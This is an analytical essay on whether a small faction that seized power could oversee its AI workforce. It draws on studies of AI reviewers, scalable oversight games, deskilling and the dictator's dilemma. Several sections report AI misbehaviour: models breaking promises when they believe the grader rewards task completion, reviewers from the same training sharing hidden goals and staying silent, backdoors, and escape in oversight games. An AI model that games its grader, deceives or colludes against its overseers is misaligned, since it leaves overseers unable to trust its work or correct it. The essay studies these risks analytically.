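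Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested eleven AI systems on ten psychology papers planted with 100 errors. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. This is a large improvement, but if the systems had missed errors independently at their individual rates, there would have been less than a 2% chance that even one error escaped them all. Running the same model three times found no further errors, so an AI reviewer's ability to keep working without tiring adds little if it only repeats the same review.

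All seven errors that escaped detection were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that the researchers reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. A faction would have reason to worry about omissions too, because an AI might hide something by leaving it out of a report instead of writing something false.

The systems also made about 3,600 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many were right. Sorting real faults from false alarms can therefore become the main job. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, quotes the lead developer of the widely used program curl as saying that AI tools still "need a human brain to filter, assess, fix", even though his project had fixed more than a hundred problems they found.

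The most favourable evidence for AI review comes from a study of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, without assuming that either the human or the AI reviews were right. They counted a criticism as fully useful if it was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met that standard with 60% of its criticisms, compared with 48% for each paper's best human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human had mentioned, and most of those were correct.

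The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human did. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI hardly reduced the variety of criticisms, but replacing all three would have lost about half of the specific points the humans made.

AI review of software has improved quickly. Yang and colleagues gave AI reviewers 1,000 past changes to public software, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The best model available in February 2026 caught 47.7% of the bugs, and the best in July caught 71.9%. The July model also caught 64.2% of the bugs that the original human reviewers had missed and developers had discovered only after accepting the change. It did worse on large changes, and scores fell by as much as 25.5% on one company's private code, where a reviewer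 more often needs to know the rest of the system. Some AI reviewers also accepted misleading descriptions of what a change did.

A faction with good AI reviewers might therefore be better protected against ordinary mistakes than most governments are today. This is a serious objection to the idea that a faction with too few human checkers must be unable to spot its AI's mistakes. However, the test contains only bugs that a person eventually noticed, so it cannot measure how often AI reviewers catch faults that no person has found.

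AI reviewers seem weakest at judging whether something should be done at all. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) covers reviews of instruction files, the documents that tell AI agents how to behave in a software project. AI reviewers commented mostly on formatting, consistency and broken references, while people more often pointed out that a rule was missing, untrue or unwarranted. In 78% of cases where both reviewed the same AI-written file, humans raised a concern that the AI had missed. Three AI reviewers given the whole project reproduced between 1.3% and 3.9% of the human concerns.

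Those figures are low because the scoring was strict. An AI comment counted as a match only if it raised the same concern as a human reviewer and pointed in the same direction. Yang and colleagues object to this kind of comparison in general, because human comments can be arbitrary and an AI may give a good review that differs from them. The finding still matters to a faction, because its AI workforce would run on documents like these. If an AI reviewer tidies the rules for a drone fleet without asking whether a rule should exist, that question is left to the few people able to ask it.

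An AI reviewer also may not read everything. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer could look up nine figures to check a financial brief. In 96% of reviews, it looked up all nine or none. It switched from none to all when the error rate stated in its instructions rose from 2% to 5%, near the point where the stated costs made checking worthwhile. A faction could fix this by ordering a full check every time, but someone would first have to notice that the reviewer had stopped looking up figures.

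### Reviewing a more capable AI

A faction might trust an older model that people had studied for years and use it to watch a newer, more capable one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well this works from four games in which AI models played overseer and adversary. The paper measures ability with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher wins about ten games in eleven. It then estimates how often oversight would succeed if the adversary's general ability were 400 points above the first overseer's.

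| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| War game | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The debate figure is the highest, but a judge who guessed at random would score 50%. In all four games, success generally fell as the gap widened.

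The estimates already allow for several rounds of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. This makes each gap smaller, but every round has to succeed. If each round works 80% of the time, three rounds all succeed only 51% of the time. Extra rounds helped most in games that favoured the overseer, and a single round was best when the adversary had a large advantage.

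The games are much simpler than real oversight, and the success rates come from lines fitted to the results, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The models had also been told to play their roles. Some details are more encouraging than the table. More capable models were better at writing a working backdoor, but no better at hiding it from the overseer once it was written. In the war game, more capable models did better as overseers but hardly any better as adversaries.

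Later experiments suggest that the method of settling a dispute considerably affects how accurately it is judged. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's appeared to fall from 85% to 79%. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify, which improved accuracy by 12.9% on average. Such methods could help a faction's checkers judge arguments they couldn't have produced themselves, but they require AI systems to disagree, which happens less often when their errors are correlated.

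### Work aimed at the reviewer

An AI worker can also adapt to the reviewer. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores each attempt and the model learns to do what scores well. The model may learn to do the task properly, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards good work.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents describing company leaders who prefer honesty and a grader that rewards finishing the task, and a second copy on documents with those preferences reversed. Both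 copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

A version of the model saved late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so further training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed would score well. The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The models were also unfinished, and OpenAI would not have released them in that state.

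Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a model in use as a kind of grader, so their result applies to AI review. If a faction's AI workers behave like the late version of o3, a clean review shows that they have learned what the reviewer rewards. It is weaker evidence of how they would behave when no reviewer is looking, or where the reviewer has a known weakness. A worker might learn, for example, that AI reviewers seldom notice omissions. The reviewers are trained models too, and may have learned to write reviews that scored well in training.

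The 9% figure is somewhat reassuring for the faction. A model that acts to please its grader will behave honestly if it expects the grader to reward honesty. A few competent people could therefore influence the behavior of millions of copies by writing a good standard. Their influence would last only as long as the copies expected someone to apply the standard, and the faction could not easily tell this obedience from loyalty.

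### Relying on one supplier

A faction has reasons to use one family of models for everything. A foreign supplier could build in a hidden loyalty to its own government, and a domestic company's engineers might do the same for the opposition. It may seem safest to have the one family that the leader's own people control build the next models, review them and report on the results.

For ordinary mistakes, using a reviewer from the same company as the AI it checks does less harm than one might expect, because models from different companies also make the same mistakes. In the leaderboard data from 2025, sharing a company raised the rate at which two models agreed on a wrong answer by only two to seven percentage points. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found a bigger difference on planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material caught 42.7% of them, while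 one review by that model and one by another company's model caught 56.7%. But two reviews by the other company's best model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a more capable model rather than from mixing companies. The study has a single author and some unverified records, so it is weak evidence on its own.

If a flaw in training gave the worker an unintended goal, a reviewer from the same training might share that goal and keep quiet about work that served it. None of these experiments tested for this, and ordinary measurements would probably not reveal it. Suppose two reviewers miss 10% of ordinary faults independently, but both ignore the one fault in a thousand that serves their shared goal. The correlation between their misses would be below 0.01, and the pair would let through 1.1% of all faults instead of 1%. These figures are close to those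 of fully independent reviewers, even though the pair would report none of the faults that could bring the faction down.

Hossain and colleagues produced a milder version of this effect. They relabelled up to a fifth of their test items so that a group of judges with a shared weakness got them wrong. The panel's verdicts became less reliable, but the correlation between its votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent.

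Relying on one supplier also makes it harder to know when the reviewers are wrong. Every measurement described here depended on people who could supply or confirm the right answers, such as the 45 scientists who spent 469 hours on their ratings. The methods that Hossain and colleagues tested for adjusting to shared errors need about 100 trusted labels, which a few dozen checkers could easily provide. But the number needed rises as reviewers improve. If each of two reviewers missed 1% of faults, with a correlation of 0.6, a tester would need about 500 known faults for a 95% chance of seeing even one that both missed. A faction short of people might let its AI supply the answers too, but the test would then measure only whether the AI's answers were consistent with each other.

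### Keeping several unrelated models

The faction could avoid depending on one model family. If it had seized a country with several AI companies, it would already own several. It could also download open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run on their own computers, and keep models from before the coup. A supplier could not alter or switch off a copy that ran on an isolated machine.

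A faction could use a foreign model as a reviewer without trusting it, by letting it raise alarms but never approve anything. If the model were disloyal, it could stay silent, which would leave the faction no worse off than without it, provided nobody took its silence as reassurance. It could also waste the faction's time with false alarms. But it would have no motive to protect the hidden goals of the faction's own AI unless it had some reason to cooperate with that AI, so this arrangement deals with the most dangerous weakness of relying on a single model family.

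A weaker model may be more useful than a strong one as a second reviewer if its misses overlap less with the first reviewer's. If the faction's main reviewer misses 10% of faults, adding an equally good one would leave 6.0% undetected, assuming their misses have the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found among leading models. Adding a much weaker reviewer that misses 34%, with a correlation of 0.07, would leave 4.4%. These correlations come from tasks where models chose between answers, so they may not hold for finding faults.

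The weaker reviewer would also flag a lot of sound work. If it flagged 34% of sound items and one item in a hundred had a fault, it would raise about 50 false alarms for each real fault it caught. The faction could have its main reviewer sort the alarms, but that reviewer would probably dismiss warnings about faults it could not detect itself.

Using two strong but unrelated reviewers would produce fewer disputes. At the error rates that Hossain and colleagues measured, two leading models would disagree on about 6% of items. Fifty checkers could read only about one hour in every 90,000 of the work produced by an AI workforce like the one in *AI 2027*, so they could not settle even a thousandth of those disputes. But if they checked only the most sensitive ten-thousandth of the work, the disputes would cover about 2,200 hours of work a day, well within the 4,000 hours they could read. This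 looks like the best arrangement open to a faction with few trusted checkers. It would still miss the roughly 5% of items that both reviewers got wrong, because the reviewers would agree and nothing would alert the checkers.

Such a system would need only a few people to run it, but they would have to be skilled. They would have to find out whether two models were unrelated, and coming from different companies is poor evidence of that. In the leaderboard data from 2025, one model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. The team would also have to test the reviewers with many kinds of planted faults, including omissions, and repeat the tests whenever a model changed. When models disagreed on a hard problem, the team would have to work out which was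 right.

A few dozen able people might manage this testing, because the amount needed depends much more on how many models there are and how often they change than on how much work the models do. But the testers would learn where every model the faction relies on fails, so an insecure leader might not allow it.

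## Whether people who approve AI work still understand it

A few dozen people might be enough to test AI reviewers and settle their disputes, but only if they understand the systems they are judging. Someone can lose that understanding, or never acquire it, and still approve work. Experiments on doctors and programmers give some idea of how this happens and how far an organisation could prevent it.

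### Four tests of understanding

Nobody fully understands a large AI system, including the people who built it. Overseeing one takes less than that, and a faction could test for it. If an AI system decides where to send police patrols, for example, its checker should be able to:

1. predict what it will do in a new case, such as a strike at the port
2. find a fault that somebody has planted in it
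3. explain why it chose one district over another, without asking the system
4. keep the patrols running if somebody switches it off.

A checker who can do none of this provides oversight in name only. Tests of whether checkers can predict the system's decisions work better with equal numbers of approvals and refusals. If the system refuses 95% of requests for extra patrols, a checker who always predicts a refusal will be right 95% of the time without knowing anything about how the system decides. With 20 evenly split cases, someone who guesses has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right.

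In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) ran tests close to these on 54 computer science students, who each had to build a web game like tic-tac-toe. Half used an AI agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own code without looking at it, and extended the game without the agent.

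The agent's users finished the first task faster and more accurately. They also did slightly better at extending the game, apparently because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the agent's users did worse at extending it. They also scored much lower on the questions, except those about how the site would behave if a piece of code changed, where they had no clear disadvantage. A checker might therefore pass a test of such predictions but fail other tests.

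With the AI agent, novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. A faction could not tell from the work its checkers had approved which of them understood a system.

### Deference to a machine that is usually right

Checkers may stop using their own judgement for a sensible reason. Suppose a checker and an AI reviewer both judge whether pieces of work are sound, their mistakes are independent, and the checker is right 90% of the time.

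| Accuracy of the AI | How often they disagree | How often the checker is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 69% |
| 90% | 18% | 50% |
| 98% | 12% | 16% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 1% |

When the AI is right 98% of the time, a checker who investigates every disagreement with it will find that he was wrong about five times out of six. In any single disagreement, the AI is therefore more likely to be right. But if he always defers to the AI, he contributes nothing, even though his own judgement would have flagged nine in ten of its mistakes. To benefit from him, the faction has to fund investigations that mostly show he was wrong, and he has to tolerate being shown wrong that often.

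Studies of doctors suggest that people find it hard to tell when to defer to AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when an AI tool made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. In a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning, however, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access would have done better to defer more. Sánchez considers the evidence of harm weak because it comes from single studies or designs with serious limitations.

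Sánchez recommends that doctors form their own view before consulting the system, and investigate when the system disagrees. A faction could require its checkers to record a verdict before seeing the AI's. This would slow them down, but it would leave a record of every disagreement, including those in which the checker later accepted the AI's verdict.

### Skills that fade from disuse

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills by relying on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas. The clinics used the tool only on some days, so the doctors still did many examinations unaided.

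In the three months before the tool arrived, 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after the clinics had got used to it, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the tool. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. The drop persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the clinics had also become much busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics could take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent looking, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks this could have affected the result significantly.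 Detection rates fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest, as one would expect if those high rates were partly due to luck.

Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations that did use AI, which is below their old unaided rate. AI usually improves detection. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which it raised the rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. This suggests that busier clinics or different patients explain part of the drop, although less attentive doctors could also do worse even with AI.

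A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill from using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. After they stopped using it, they did about as well as they had at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

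Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the Polish doctors were tested, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary and due more to attention than ability. In an earlier experiment that both teams cite, doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was marking polyps.

A faction's checkers would be in the same position as the Polish doctors, because they would always be working with AI. Making them do some of their work unaided might not be enough to preserve their skills. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, so if AI did cause the drop, that much practice did not prevent it. A faction would do better to plant faults regularly in the work and measure whether its checkers were finding fewer of them.

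### Beginners who never acquire the skill

An expert who has grown careless may regain their skill, but a beginner who has always delegated never developed it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar software library. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

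The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a checker needs most. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. AI didn't save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to it.

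Scores varied a lot with how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then delegated | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
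| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better scorers may have been keener to learn. Still, the people in the first and fourth rows worked in nearly the same way, except that those in the first row then checked that they understood the result. The experiment also lasted only about an hour and used GPT-4o, an old model, so it can't show the effects of years of work with much better AI.

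Some evidence suggests that AI can also help people build skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies, though they studied only six doctors. A tool that points out polyps shows trainees what to look for, but trainee programmers have little to do when AI writes the whole program.

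A faction could order its trainees to work without AI, but the order would be hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot with stricter warnings, about a quarter of participants still did. The researchers had to move to another recruitment platform and record people's screens.

### Explanations that persuade without informing

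Having an AI system explain everything it does may not help the person who has to approve its work. The agent that Balepur and colleagues tested summarised its work and displayed every change for approval, yet its users understood their code less well than the students who had written their own. Users who accepted the changes automatically scored 62% on the questions, and those who approved them file by file scored 78%, which was still below the chatbot users' average. People whose code had a higher proportion of explanatory comments also tended to understand it less, although that comparison covered only 27 people.

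By contrast, the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study who asked for explanations did well. They may have learned more because they asked about something they wanted to know, whereas the agent gave its users a summary whether they wanted one or not.

Explanations could also mislead checkers. If a faction trained its AI on whether checkers accepted its explanations, the training would reward convincing explanations even when they were false. The faction could test for this by giving checkers the same mix of sound and faulty work, with explanations for only some of the checkers. Explanations that raised approval of both kinds of work would be persuading checkers without helping them tell sound work from faulty.

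In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warn that AI tools can leave scientists with "illusions of understanding", in which they believe they understand more than they do. Huxley's *AI traps and illusions* describes one of these, the illusion of depth, as mistaking the AI's knowledge for one's own. Another is the illusion of breadth, in which researchers come to focus on the questions that AI can test and overlook the rest. A faction's checkers might similarly run thousands of automated tests for known faults and conclude that they had examined the system thoroughly.

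Messeri and Crockett did not test their argument with an experiment, and the students in Balepur's study do not fit it very well. Students who used the agent reported that they understood their code less, and students' ratings of their own understanding tended to match their scores. They still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. One student rarely reviewed its changes despite expecting this to be harmful in the long run.

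Working programmers report similar problems. In the survey for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64% of respondents named reduced understanding of AI-generated code as a problem and 74% named over-dependence, though most also said AI helped them learn. Of 20 programmers interviewed, 15 said they prepared for unfamiliar work by asking the AI to explain it, while only six consulted documentation or other references. In another survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), respondents said they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do when using AI.

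If checkers know when they don't understand something, the faction could ask them whether they understand the work they approve. This would take almost no effort, but it would work only if checkers could admit ignorance without losing their jobs.

### Solving a problem and understanding it

Mathematicians have had to think about this distinction because AI now solves problems they could not. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement criticising AI companies for treating famous problems as a benchmark. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, describes the statement as a sign of growing alarm in the field. Days earlier, OpenAI had announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

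The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for reaching conceptual understanding (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*). In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had usually found a new method, so a solution was good evidence of understanding. A solution produced by a machine is much weaker evidence. The medallists also say that understanding takes time and contact between people (reported in 홍, 2026, *AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협"⋯필즈상 25인의 경고*).

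People can learn a lot even from a failed attempt. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He wrote out the cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125), took the differences between neighbours (7, 19, 37, 61), then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), and finally got a row of 6s. He later found that repeatedly taking differences of *n*th powers always leads to a row in which every number is *n*!, the product of the whole numbers up to *n*. A child who asked an AI for the proof would have got a better answer but probably missed the pattern.

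A faction's AI might develop a training method that makes the next model pass every safety test. The people checking the method could confirm that the model passes, but unless they understood why the method worked, they could not predict when it would stop working.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will not age well. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he notes that people have already produced arguments too long for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which fills thousands of pages. He writes that interpreting what AI produces may take "a village of mathematicians", as some human work does. This is a good reply for mathematics, where thousands of people are free to study a published proof, but a faction that kept its AI secret would have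 to find enough interpreters among the people it trusted.

### Training new checkers

Some of a faction's checkers will die, defect or fall behind as the models change, so it will need to train others. As an invented example, suppose it has 50 checkers and assigns ten of them to teach full time for five years, with five students each. That takes 50 years of expert work. If all 50 students qualify and the faction trusts one in five of them, it gains ten new checkers, who will need another five years to make up for the checking their teachers didn't do. Distrust makes training inefficient because the faction has to teach every student but can use only some of them. A faction that chose its students for loyalty first would waste less teaching, but it would have fewer talented people to choose from.

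With good AI tutors, ten human teachers might supervise hundreds of students instead of 50. A student who asks an AI about concepts but solves the problems himself, as the better scorers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did, may learn quickly. For general skills such as programming and statistics, AI tutoring probably solves most of the problem.

Letting AI teach people how to catch AI misbehavior is risky. A misaligned tutor could teach everything correctly except the one technique that would expose it, and students would have no way of knowing what was missing. The faction could reduce the risk by using textbooks and models from before the coup, and by testing graduates on planted faults the tutor had never seen. Those precautions work best for kinds of faults people already know about.

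New checkers also need people to argue with. Crockett says in *Doing more but learning less* (2024), a Yale news release, that science is a social practice that benefits from diverse standpoints. Messeri and Crockett warn that AI could produce scientific "monocultures", in which a few methods and questions crowd out the others and errors become harder to notice. A few dozen people who learned from the same ten teachers and the same AI tutor, and who are not allowed to discuss their work with anyone else, would be especially prone to becoming a monoculture. The faction could let students publish on harmless topics or send them abroad, though some of those sent abroad might not come back.

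### Rulers who never understood the work

One might object that this problem is not new. Kings could not judge their physicians' remedies, and few presidents could design a bridge or a nuclear reactor. Governments function anyway, because a ruler can often get reliable work from people without understanding what they do.

People who don't understand an AI's work can sometimes judge it by its results instead. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two doctors as usual. AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group. A health minister could rely on these results without knowing anything about neural networks, because missed cancers eventually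 make people ill and other doctors diagnose them.

A faction could judge much of its AI's work by its results, but it couldn't detect a hidden goal that way, because the goal may not affect results until the AI acts on it.

Rulers have also relied on rival advisers. Franklin Roosevelt was known for giving overlapping jobs to officials who disliked each other, so that each had a reason to expose the other's mistakes. A faction could similarly set teams of checkers or unrelated AI models against each other, but somebody would have to judge between them. Roosevelt could often do that himself because the arguments were about farm prices or public works. But when two experts disagree about the inside of a neural network, a leader may be able to judge only which of them sounds more confident.

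Independent professions may matter most. A ruler can drive across a bridge he doesn't understand because the engineer learned from people the ruler did not appoint, the inspector works for somebody else, and other engineers would notice a bad design. In medicine, an independent evaluation found that an AI model hospitals were using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed poorly. Given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who would not, the model ranked them correctly only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. According to Sánchez, routine use had not revealed the problem.

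A faction could leave most professions alone and keep these benefits for bridges and medicine. It is much less likely to allow an independent profession of AI inspectors. But it could read what foreign researchers publish about detecting hidden goals and try their methods on its own models. This might save its checkers years of work, though they would need enough skill to tell whether a method developed for somebody else's AI also worked on theirs.

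The comparison with earlier rulers also leaves out the accidental protection they got from employing many different people. A king who could not follow his treasury's accounts relied on hundreds of clerks with different friends, grudges and ambitions, and a plot that needed all of them would probably have leaked. If copies of one AI model do the clerks' work, they may all have the same goals, and a ruler who does not understand the model will not understand any of its copies.

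## How warnings fail to reach a ruler who punishes critics

A ruler who doesn't understand his AI depends on others to tell him when it goes wrong. An expert who finds a fault may keep quiet, or report it to a superior who doesn't pass it on. Training more experts would not solve this problem, because the expert already knows about the fault but the warning doesn't reach the ruler, who can act on it.

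### What it costs to pass on a warning

Suppose an engineer working for the faction notices that the AI that designs new models behaves differently when it seems to think nobody is recording it. Her warning has to get past four people, and each has a reason to stop it:

1. The engineer may be wrong, in which case she has accused the regime's most valuable possession and may look like a saboteur. If she is right, investigators will ask how long she has known.
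2. Her team leader approved the system last month, so he would have to admit a mistake.
3. The security chief has assured the leader that the AI is safe, and has rivals who would use the report against him. He can order more tests, which costs him nothing and puts off the decision.
4. The leader would have to switch off or restrict the AI that keeps him in power, on the word of someone he may not trust.

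Whether somebody passes on a warning depends partly on how sure they are. If a true warning brings a reward *b* and a false alarm brings a punishment *c*, speaking up is worthwhile only when the chance that the fault is real exceeds *c* / (*b* + *c*). If the punishment is nine times the reward, people will speak only when they are more than 90% sure, and evidence that an AI has a hidden goal will seldom make anyone that sure. If the leader also punished silence about a real fault as severely as a false alarm, the threshold would fall to 47%, but he would have to prove what the silent person had known.

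Even moderate reluctance to pass on warnings adds up. If the engineer, the team leader and the security chief each pass on half of the warnings they have, one in eight reaches the ruler. The ruler then learns almost nothing from hearing no warnings, which lowers the chance of a serious fault only from 10% to 9.4%. In the earlier example, a diligent checker's clean report lowered it to about 5%.

Soviet intelligence reports from 1941 show how warnings can fail near the top. In March, Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, sent Stalin a summary of reports about German invasion plans, but concluded that talk of war that spring was probably British or German disinformation. He may have believed this, but he also knew that Stalin's police had shot several of his predecessors. In June, five days before Germany invaded, the head of state security forwarded a warning from an informant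 in the German air force. Stalin wrote an obscenity on it and called the informant a spreader of disinformation.

### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe named this general problem in a 1998 chapter, *The Dictator's Dilemma*. The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to say anything that might displease him, so he knows less about what they think and has more reason to feel insecure. Threatening them or paying them vast sums does not help him find out whether their devotion is real.

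Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) modeled this formally in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* Their opening example is Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian dictator, who stepped onto a balcony in December 1989 expecting applause, was visibly shocked when the crowd jeered, and was dead within four days.

In the model, a popular ruler always sees public support, and an unpopular one sees it with a probability *q* that rises with repression. If a ruler initially puts the chance that he is popular at *p*, then after seeing support he should put it at *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*). For a ruler who starts at 40%, seeing support raises the estimate to 87% if *q* is 10%, but only to 43% if *q* is 90%.

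A ruler facing a cheering crowd can mobilise his security forces, which is expensive and may be unnecessary, or gamble that the cheering is sincere. Gehlbach and colleagues add that repression makes mobilising cheaper, because the forces are already on the payroll. A very repressive ruler therefore mobilises whatever the crowd does, and survives without knowing what people think. The rulers who gamble, and sometimes lose as Ceaușescu did, are moderately repressive and were probably unpopular to begin with. Fear deprives a ruler of information, but Wintrobe's conclusion that it makes him less secure does not always follow.

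A faction worried about its own AI would gain less than the rulers in the model do in return for the information it lost by punishing critics. Its equivalent of mobilising is to shut the AI down or retrain it as a precaution, and frightening people does not make that easier. It becomes harder as AI replaces more of the people who could have run the country without it. So the faction can't easily copy the most repressive rulers in the model, who always take precautions instead of finding out whether they need to.

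### The flaw in the Chernobyl reactor

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 had a fault that Soviet specialists already knew about. That August, Soviet scientists told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the operators had caused the accident by breaking the rules, and the agency's safety advisers found this plausible. The advisers shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design in the IAEA report *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which includes the findings of a later Soviet commission.

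The reactor was an RBMK, a type controlled with rods that absorb neutrons and so slow the nuclear reaction. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, with water beneath it when the rod was fully raised. When the rod came down, the graphite first pushed this water out of the bottom of the reactor. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part arrived. If the operators had raised nearly all the rods, an emergency shutdown could briefly increase the reactor's power.

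| Date | What specialists learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1975 | An accident at the Leningrad plant pointed to weaknesses in the design | Officials blamed a manufacturing defect and did not tell those running RBMK plants the real causes |
| May 1976 | The institute that gave scientific advice on the reactor wanted a second, faster shutdown system | The industry installed one only after 1986 |
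| Late 1983 | Tests at the Ignalina plant and at Chernobyl's own Unit 4 showed that lowering the rods could raise the power | The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised changes, but did not make them |
| December 1984 | Expert groups proposed ways to bring older RBMKs closer to the safety rules | The groups ignored some of the characteristics that mattered in 1986 |

The scientific manager, a separate body from the design engineer, called the effect discovered in 1983 extremely dangerous and suggested that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The design engineer recommended a limit on how many rods operators could raise completely, but nobody put the limit into the operating instructions. According to the IAEA, people apparently believed the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur, and then forgot about it.

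The operators therefore did not know that their shutdown button could make things worse. Viktor Bryukhanov, the plant's director, told the Politburo (1986), the Soviet leadership's top committee, that he and his staff had thought the button very reliable. He said he had not known why the rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the reactor, or that something similar had happened at Leningrad in 1975. During the test that ended in the explosion, this fell to the equivalent of six to eight rods. The later Soviet commission calculated that with the equivalent of seven rods, an emergency shutdown would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds. The IAEA thinks this effect was probably decisive, though nobody knows for certain what started the surge.

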